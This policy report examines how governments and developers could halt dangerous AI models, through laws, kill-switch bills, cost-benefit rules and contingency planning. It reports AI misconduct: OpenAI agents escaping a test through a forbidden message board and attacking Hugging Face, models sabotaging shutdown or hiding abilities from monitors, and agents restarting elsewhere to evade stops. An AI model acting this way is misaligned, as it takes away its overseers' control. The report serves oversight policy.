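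Makers of high-risk systems must build in a stop button or something similar, and an organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, so they may not be in force yet. Perez points out that no public authority can order anyone to press the button. An authority can have a running system disabled only as part of a recall, and the company may get up to 15 working days to act first.

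South Korea's power is broader on paper, but Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency, because every agency holds it and none is responsible for preparing to use it. Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service whose provider refuses to correct violations. Since July 2026, providers of human-like chatbots in China have also had to limit or stop a service if they discover a major security threat. Privacy regulators have separate powers, which Italy's regulator used against ChatGPT.

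No American law gives officials a power designed to halt AI. Export controls restrict access by foreigners, so they are poorly suited to dangers from Americans or from the model itself. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can show the government a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. By its terms, the section creating the scheme does not authorise a compulsory licence. California requires developers to report serious incidents, and New York will from January 2027, but neither state's law lets the official who receives the report stop the model.

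### Two American proposals

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would apply to systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company that offers them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

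A covered incident could be a model sabotaging a shutdown order, hiding an ability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage would also count. The act covers only incidents that have already happened. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used for an attack probably wouldn't qualify, so the act would have been a doubtful basis for halting Fable 5.

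The bill might not have covered the best-known recent loss of control either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company hasn't made available to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, though one could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the sponsors probably didn't write it with this case in mind.

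Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, but it was still in committee at the end of November. He will join the House leadership in January, which should help if he has to introduce it again. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that only a different bill, from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance before 2027.

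Anthropic's draft bill would set a much higher threshold. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) says the government would then have to convince a court.

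Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The criticism has some force, since Commerce halted Fable 5 in an afternoon without a judge. A court test would guard against a halt based on weak evidence, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in that protection. In June it had called for governments to be able to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That standard doesn't require imminent harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, said the draft left out some of what the company ultimately wants in law.

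### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system in operation. The other four mostly require stopping a service or a customer's use of it. The survey leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so the count understates what regulators can do in established industries. California, for example, suspended the self-driving company Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021.

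In 972 of the 1,213 AI incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the system. He started with 1,400 incidents, which two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified independently. He settled their disagreements using rules fixed in advance and his own judgement, and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
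| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In 632 of the 972 cases, a halt was possible in principle, but something it needed was missing. Perez judged that this was legal authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. But for agentic systems, which act over many steps with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. New legal powers would therefore achieve little for these systems unless companies also built the means to stop them.

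The split between law and technology is the weakest of these results. Under Perez's rules, deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms automatically counted as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. The two models' judgments of whether a stop was feasible also matched in only about 60% of incidents.

They agreed about 80% of the time on what stopped the system, if anything did. But they could still be wrong when they agreed, and when Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed, Perez changed the answer in five. It is also hard to distinguish a stop from a late reaction. Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian counts as a stop, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child does not.

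The 80% figure also comes from a database of things that went wrong, which probably misses many halts that quietly prevented harm. The figure doesn't show how many of the 972 systems should have been stopped. Some caused minor harm once, and halting them could have done more harm than good.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real and *H* the harm it would then cause. A halt removes only a share of that harm, *r*, because some users switch to a substitute or evade the halt. The expected benefit is therefore *p × r × H*. The cost, *C*, includes lost lawful use, lost trust and any rush before the halt, and people bear it whether or not the danger is real. A halt is worthwhile if:

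*p × r × H > C*, or equivalently *p > C ÷ (r × H)*

Suppose the cost is 10 and the harm at stake is 200.

| Share of harm removed (*r*) | The danger must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 100% |

In the last row, even certainty wouldn't justify a halt. Whether a halt would remove the danger matters as much as how dangerous the model is, though arguments about halting a model tend to concentrate on how dangerous it is.

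For an open-weight model, *r* depends mostly on timing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 specialised chips or more, but running a copy takes only a few, so governments can watch for training much more easily than they can find copies. A halt that might remove nearly all the harm just before release might remove almost none a week later.

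One weakness of the rule is that a false alarm may damage trust more than a halt that turns out to be right. In the example with *r* at 0.5, if a false alarm adds 5 to the cost, the threshold rises from 10% to about 14%.

A bigger problem is that a large enough *H* seems to justify almost any halt. With *H* at 20,000 and *r* at 0.5, a 0.1% chance of danger is enough to justify one. But an official who halted models at that probability would stop about 999 harmless ones for every dangerous one. Companies and the public would probably stop cooperating long before then, which would raise the cost of each halt far above 10. Officials facing a possible catastrophe can reasonably act on a low probability, but they still need evidence for that probability.

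Even with rough estimates, the rule helps identify which disagreements affect the decision. If experts' estimates of *p* range from 20% to 60% and *r* is 0.5, the experts can all support the halt in the example. If *r* is 0.1, the decision depends on whose estimate is right.

### Scoring a jailbreak

The severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies would score jailbreaks on four criteria. Anthropic intends it to help companies decide how to respond, but the scores could also inform the three estimates in the rule.

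| Criterion | Low score | High score | Mainly informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts | *r* |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack | *H* |
| Ease of use | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try | *p* |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already online | *p* |

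Capability gain affects *r* because attackers can switch to weaker models. Suppose a jailbreak is easy to find and works the first time, so there is a 60% chance of an attack before the developer fixes it. If attackers could do 97% of the same damage with weaker models, halting this one would remove only 3% of the harm. The expected benefit would be 0.6 × 0.03 × 200, or 3.6, well below a cost of 10.

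If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak that Amazon reported in June would score very low on capability gain. Testers would need to try many variations of the technique to score its breadth fairly, which takes time.

The proposed scale doesn't measure the losses a halt would cause, and it covers only misuse by people, so it would not help with a model that resists its developer's control. The companies drafting it would also be scoring their own products, so government testers would need to be able to check the scores.

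### Withdrawing a model or blocking one use

An official can often choose something milder than a full shutdown. The steps that the Kill Switch Act lists for consideration include slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities and moving users to an earlier version. The best choice is the option with the largest net benefit, so a full shutdown can pass the basic test and still be the wrong choice. In this invented example, *H* is again 200.

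| | Block hacking requests | Withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm removed | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cost | 2 | 10 |
| Net benefit if *p* is 20% | 14 | 10 |
| Net benefit if *p* is 60% | 46 | 50 |

Withdrawing the model prevents a little more harm but costs much more, so it is the better choice only if the danger is more than 40% likely.

But a narrow halt requires a way to separate dangerous use from harmless use, and a jailbreak is evidence that the existing safeguards can't do this reliably. If the narrow halt stopped only 10% of the harm, withdrawal would be better once the danger was more than 10% likely. An order written narrowly can also have broad effects, as the Fable 5 order did. Officials should ask the company what it can separate before they write the order.

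### Published triggers or discretion

If a law defines in advance what triggers a halt, companies know what to prepare for, and officials can't as easily single out a company they dislike. A clear trigger can also push a hesitant official to act. In March 2022, the London Metal Exchange's executives relied on their own judgement and waited too long to halt trading.

A fixed trigger for halting AI may have a worse side effect than the magnet effect in stock markets, where traders rush to sell before a halt. A developer usually tests its own model and is the first to learn of a dangerous result. If a certain score meant an automatic shutdown, the developer would have a reason to test less or to score its model leniently. Evaluators who work inside the company and have a right to publish would make both harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to accept such evaluators, but only voluntarily.

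Any list of triggers will also miss some dangers, as the Kill Switch Act's list might have missed the attack on Hugging Face. A sensible compromise would be to publish a trigger that requires a decision rather than a halt. After a high severity score, an official could have one day to decide whether to act and would have to record the reasons either way. This would leave room for judgement but make it harder to do nothing by default.

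### Secret orders, appeals and expiry dates

There are serious reasons to order a halt quickly and in secret. Advance notice gives attackers time to find as many software flaws as they can before they lose access to the model. It also lets a rival collect the model's answers to train its own. Publishing the reasons for the halt could teach people the jailbreak or expose an intelligence source. If a company is about to release a model for download, a day's delay could make the halt nearly useless.

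These arguments support keeping the timing and technical details secret while the danger lasts, but not withholding the reasons from the company, which needs to know what to fix, or from a court, which can hear evidence in private. Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely. Officials may not realise that a dozen other models can do the same thing unless they show the evidence to someone who has tested those models.

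An appeal need not delay a halt. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. Customers who depend on the model would have no right to appeal under the bill. It requires a report to Congress but no public statement of reasons.

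Anthropic's draft would involve a court before the halt. This needn't take long, since American courts have issued emergency orders against networks of hijacked computers. But the harm can continue while officials prepare their case, and judges might read "imminent risk" as requiring the danger to be more likely than not. They would then reject halts that are worthwhile at a 10% or 20% chance of harm. For a fast-moving danger, it seems better to let the government act first and justify the halt to a judge within days, provided that the judge can end it.

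The Kill Switch Act also lacks an expiry date. Perez proposes that emergency orders lapse after a short period unless officials show again that they are necessary. An expiry date matters because the evidence changes quickly. Suppose each week of a halt costs 10, the harm at stake each week is 200 and *r* is 0.5. At a 15% chance of danger, the expected benefit of the first week is 15, so the halt is justified. If a search of the company's records then lowers the chance to 5%, the expected benefit of another week falls to 5, and the halt should end. An expiry date makes officials redo this calculation, but it won't help much if they can renew the order without new evidence.

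## Carrying out and ending an AI halt

An instruction to stop an automated system achieves little if the people running it don't know what to switch off. The American trading firm Knight Capital had this problem on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent orders to stock exchanges for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. An AI model can be harder to stop because copies may run on several companies' servers and people may have given it access to their email, payments and other systems.

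### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one server and nobody checked the work, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old program, so some orders started the old program on the missed server.

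The old program originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere and didn't retest the program. When the market opened on 1 August, the program therefore kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders, and turned 212 of them into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

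Staff had several chances to limit the damage. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Managers then saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The technology team searched for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program there too.

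The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If they had disconnected the router before investigating, Knight would have lost some business, but its losses would have stopped growing. The failed fix also shows that reverting to an earlier version is safe only if someone has tested that version under current conditions.

A rule from 2010 already required brokers to block orders automatically if they exceeded preset financial limits or looked like errors or duplicates. Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken this rule, and agreed to let an independent consultant review its controls. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million* listed a way to halt a system that behaves abnormally among the missing controls, and advised other brokers to take note. In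 September 2013 the SEC's chair asked the exchanges to work on kill switches, which cut off a firm whose trading gets out of control. Since January 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders at once.

A kill switch would have left Knight holding whatever it had already bought. Stopping an AI agent likewise doesn't undo the payments it has made or the messages it has sent.

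### Where a halt can act

The speeds below are rough estimates for well-prepared organisations, since hardly anyone has measured them.

| Where the halt acts | Who acts | Speed | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Minutes to hours | Copies on other companies' servers |
| Cloud resellers | Cloud company | Hours | Copies at other resellers |
| Products built on the model | Developer or the product's maker | Hours to days | The product, using another model |
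| Running agents | Organisations that run them or control their access | Minutes to days | Commands already sent |
| Downloaded copies | Download sites and companies that rent out computers | Days or longer | Private copies |

The developer's service is usually the fastest place to carry out a halt. Anthropic cut off Claude Fable 5's users less than five hours after the US order arrived, and an automatic rule could do this in seconds.

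**Cloud resellers.** Cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models and may run them on their own servers. *Deployment Corrections* recommends that developers keep a record of everyone who hosts a copy and require them by contract to carry out a halt. Developers should also know how long a halt takes to spread. Perez notes that Microsoft's internal standard for AI requires its teams to state how long a rollback would take to reach every place a system runs.

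**Products built on the model.** When a developer cuts off a company that uses its model to answer customers' questions, the company's product may fail or switch to another supplier's model. Switching keeps the service running, but the danger remains if the other model has the same flaw. Legal duties can also fall on the wrong company. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, even if only the original developer can switch the system off.

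**Running agents.** An agent combines a model with a program that carries out the model's instructions, and the two often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent: the model, the model's servers, the program's tools, the program's server, the chips and the power supply. None is enough by itself. If the model stops, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If one tool is cut off, the program may try another, and if its server is shut down, it can restart elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need.

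An agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems, are often a better target. Whoever issued them can cancel them without knowing where the agent is running. But this works only if the organisation has a list of them, and an agent may have copied a key or opened an account that isn't on the list. If people and agents share a key, cancelling it locks out the people too, so it helps to give each agent its own key.

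A sudden stop can itself cause harm. Suppose an agent is paying 500 invoices and someone stops it after 300. If the agent that replaces it has no record of those payments, it may pay the same 300 invoices again. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but doesn't define that term.

A capable agent might also resist. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, after using a message board they weren't supposed to have. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez argues that a stop mechanism should work without the agent's cooperation and should check who is giving the command, so that an attacker can't shut down a useful system by posing as an official.

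### Measures short of a shutdown

*Deployment Corrections* groups a developer's options into five kinds. The table gives an example of each kind and a weakness that could make it the wrong choice.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block suspects, or admit only approved users | Attackers open new accounts or take over approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Allow fewer requests an hour | One dangerous answer may be enough |
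| Limits on features | Filter answers, or stop customers retraining the model | New wording may get past a filter |
| Limits on use | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut off outside tools | The developer must know what customers are doing |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power it off or destroy it | Lawful users lose it too |

Developers can combine these measures. For example, a developer could keep a model available but let only approved security researchers use it to analyse software flaws.

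The framework has four stages, borrowed from cybersecurity. In preparation, the developer decides which dangers to look for, what will trigger a response and who may order it. Monitoring and analysis means watching for those dangers and separating real incidents from false alarms. Execution covers restricting the model, warning governments and other companies, and switching to backup systems. Recovery and follow-up includes repairing the model, deciding whether to restore it and finding out why earlier checks missed the problem.

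One of the framework's invented scenarios illustrates why the preparation matters. Between 1 and 2 am, a model starts giving irrelevant answers because one copy of it is secretly using the other copies' computing power. An automatic limit suspends the service for everyone except essential users. By 5 am the security team has found that the system has been hacked. The chief executive is asleep, but the team's leader already has the authority to shut the model down completely and does so. Night staff at the London Metal Exchange had no authority to shut down the nickel market in 2022.

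Giving more people the authority to halt an AI system makes needless halts more likely. The framework therefore suggests taking mild measures, such as filtering, on weaker evidence than a shutdown would require. Developers also need contracts that permit emergency restrictions. Without them, a developer that has promised its customers near-constant service may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model too soon.

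### Preparing for a loss of control

A system that escapes its developer's control is harder to stop than one that people misuse. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers also disagreed about which warning signs matter most. Detection depended mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently during tests.

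They also warned that firewalls and other standard security tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They recommended agreed criteria for detecting a loss of control, clear procedures for escalating a response, regular exercises and fast-acting containment measures.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a scale that could help governments set thresholds for action. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, level 4 includes measurable harm or signs that a model is strategically hiding its behaviour, and level 5 means that control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work. A government could require an outside investigation at level 2 and a halt at level 4, since a halt at level 5 would come too late.

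Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Responders can still try to contain and neutralise the system in the first case. If control can't be regained, the only useful measures are those taken beforehand to reduce what the system could attack.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants in a RAND crisis exercise also wanted faster technical analysis, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan before the crisis began. China has started to write such plans, though a written plan is weak evidence that people could carry it out. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September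 2025.

Drills would provide better evidence. They can reveal missing phone numbers, unclear authority or a reseller that can't switch off its copy. A tabletop discussion is cheap but won't reveal technical faults, while a live test can interrupt service to customers or cause an accident. In October 2011 Knight tested its disaster recovery systems over a weekend. One trading desk kept using the test data on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. A sensible compromise is to practise on a small share of real traffic and check afterwards that everything has returned to normal.

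### Getting several developers to stop

When several models can give an attacker the same help, a halt has to cover all of them to prevent most of the harm. But lawful users then lose the substitutes that most programmers relied on during the Fable 5 halt.

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed a five-step scheme for this problem:

1. Developers or outside auditors test leading models for dangerous abilities.
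2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same.
4. The developer investigates the danger and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

The scheme is mainly about development, but under it companies would also restrict similar models already in use. Alaga and Schuett do not specify what counts as similar. In an emergency, the best test is whether another model gives attackers the same help, rather than whether it is similar in size or design. Testers can check this by giving it the same tasks.

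AI companies could pause in four ways, which American competition law treats differently. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they treat agreements between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a formal pact to pause could fall into that category. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low, but the companies are unlikely to all stop. If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk falls in between. A law requiring the pause would largely remove the problem, because the companies would be complying with the law rather than conspiring.

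Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating, would also help prove an illegal agreement.

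The problem became more pressing in September 2026, when the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Nine days later, Scripps News reported on a lawsuit alleging that the companies coordinated to slow development, which could harm their paying subscribers (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

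AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to gain protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable because leading companies could use a pause to protect their position. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce presented its contributors with another option, that courts and regulators can already distinguish narrow safety cooperation from collusion under existing law, so no exemption is needed.

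An emergency halt needs much less cooperation than a general slowdown. A developer could warn its rivals about a dangerous technique and let each one decide for itself whether to stop. The warning would still spread knowledge of the technique, so it should go only to a few named security staff. If voluntary action isn't enough, a government with the legal power could order each company to stop.

### Keeping essential services running

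A backup model reduces the harm to lawful users, but it has to be ready beforehand. The developer needs enough computing power to run it and must check that it doesn't share the fault. In the scenario about stolen computing power, the developer offers no older model until it knows whether the older ones behave the same way. Switching to a backup can also break customers' software, for example if the backup only accepts shorter requests than the newer model did. Testing and maintaining a backup costs money even if nobody ever needs it.

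Even a short interruption could be dangerous for some users, such as emergency services. Exemptions let them continue, but also give attackers a reason to break into the exempt accounts. In another scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a developer rejects exemptions because of this risk. Companies will also lobby for exemptions. It is safer to exempt particular tasks than whole organisations, and to move essential users to human staff or ordinary software where possible.

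*Deployment Corrections* suggests that developers could pool the cost of the disruption that withdrawals cause, as shipowners pool losses in mutual insurance clubs. This would make a developer less reluctant to halt a dangerous model, though the arrangement would need rules to stop careless developers from relying on everyone else's payments.

### Logs, restart conditions and a staged return

Investigators need records of what the model did, who used it and which version was running. These records can show whom to warn and whether anyone exploited the danger. If nobody did, that may justify ending the halt early. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve the model and its activity records when they carry out an order. Keeping these records puts privacy at risk because they contain people's conversations. Developers can reduce this risk by sealing the relevant records, limiting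 who may read them and deleting them on a set date.

A restart condition should state which test the model must pass, who will run it and what happens if the model fails. In 1933, depositors could tell from a bank's licence to reopen that officials had reviewed it. A developer could similarly publish the result of an outside test, though if the test is fixed, the developer may be tempted to correct only the problems it covers.

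The number of attempts matters too. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get help with an attack and all fail. If attackers' attempts were like the testers', this would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of their attempts succeed. To show that fewer than 0.1% succeed, the testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Real attackers will try things the testers didn't think of, so some of the attempts should come from skilled people who are free to change their approach.

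A staged return can reveal faults that the tests missed. If a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000, a first stage with 100,000 conversations a day should produce about ten bad ones on the first day. A staged return is less useful against attackers, who can wait until everyone has access. It also prolongs the losses of people who regain access last.

### When anyone can download the model

The developer of an open-weight model can stop its own service and publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install that version. *Deployment Corrections* excludes such models because most of the restrictions it describes would be unenforceable. The same problem arises if somebody steals a closed model. The remaining options are to act on hosts and distributors and to strengthen defences.

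Large-scale use of an AI model needs many chips, which most people rent from cloud companies. *Deployment Corrections* suggests that these companies check the identity of large customers, such as new ones renting more than 1,000 chips for three months, and keep a direct line to law enforcement. These measures could interrupt a large operation but would miss someone running a single copy of the model on a few chips. Closer monitoring would intrude on many lawful customers.

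**Distributors.** A site that hosts models for download can remove one within hours of deciding to. Removal makes the model harder for newcomers to find, but people who already have a copy can share it elsewhere. The effect might resemble that of the sanctions on Tornado Cash, which greatly reduced use without ending it. Perez surveyed AI rules and found none addressed to these sites, so a halt would probably depend on their goodwill. He points to the voluntary coalition of companies that worked to contain the Conficker computer worm of 2008. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

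Defenders can also download the model, run it on widely used software, and repair the flaws an attacker would find before they are exploited. This works best if they start before the model's release, because software makers may face hundreds of reports at once, many users install repairs late, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw.

### A worked example

Suppose that at 9 am on a Tuesday, outside researchers show a developer that a jailbreak makes its best model write working attacks on software used in hospitals. The model runs on the developer's servers and those of two resellers, and nobody can download it. The timings and results in this example are invented, and an unprepared company would respond much more slowly.

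| Time | Action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 9 am | The security team saves the logs and repeats the researchers' test | The whole danger |
| 10 am | The duty manager blocks the reported prompts and warns the software's makers and the government | Reworded prompts |
| 11 am | Testers reword the prompts and try the same tasks on rival models | Reworded prompts |
| Noon | The duty manager withdraws the model and moves users to a tested older one | Resellers' copies and running agents |
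| 1 pm | Resellers switch off their copies, and customers cancel suspect agents' credentials | Commands already sent |
| 3 pm | Staff try to reach the model by every route on their list | Routes missing from the list |
| 9 am Wednesday | The developer publishes a restart condition and the time of its next update | Attacks already written |

The developer uses the 11 am tests to decide how far the halt should go. Reworded prompts get past the block in 6 of 20 attempts, so a narrow restriction isn't enough. The model completes 15 of 20 attack tasks, while the best rival completes 1. Withdrawing the model should therefore remove much of the danger, which strengthens the case for a halt under the decision rule. If the rivals had completed 14 tasks, withdrawing this model alone would have achieved little, and the developer would have done better to focus on warning them and helping to repair the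 software.

If the jailbreak was already public, the manager should have withdrawn the model at 10 am and tested afterwards, because attackers could have used those two hours. If only the researchers knew about it, waiting for the tests was reasonable.

Hospitals that use the model to summarise patients' notes move to the older version, which the developer has already checked with the same attack tasks. The only exemption is for the software's makers, who get supervised access to the withdrawn model to look for related flaws.

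By Tuesday evening, it is clear from the logs that two customers obtained working attacks before the halt. Withdrawing the model doesn't prevent the use of those attacks, so the software's makers release an emergency fix and the government contacts hospitals that haven't installed it. The developer suspends both accounts and gives their records to the police. One of the accounts may belong to a legitimate security researcher, so that customer can appeal.

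The model can restart only after outside testers fail to defeat the new safeguard in 3,000 varied attempts and skilled attackers then fail to defeat it in a week of trying. The first version fails on the second day, and the developer repairs it and starts the test again. When a later version passes, 1% of users get the model back two days before everyone else. If no version has passed after a month, the developer retires the model and deletes the resellers' copies.
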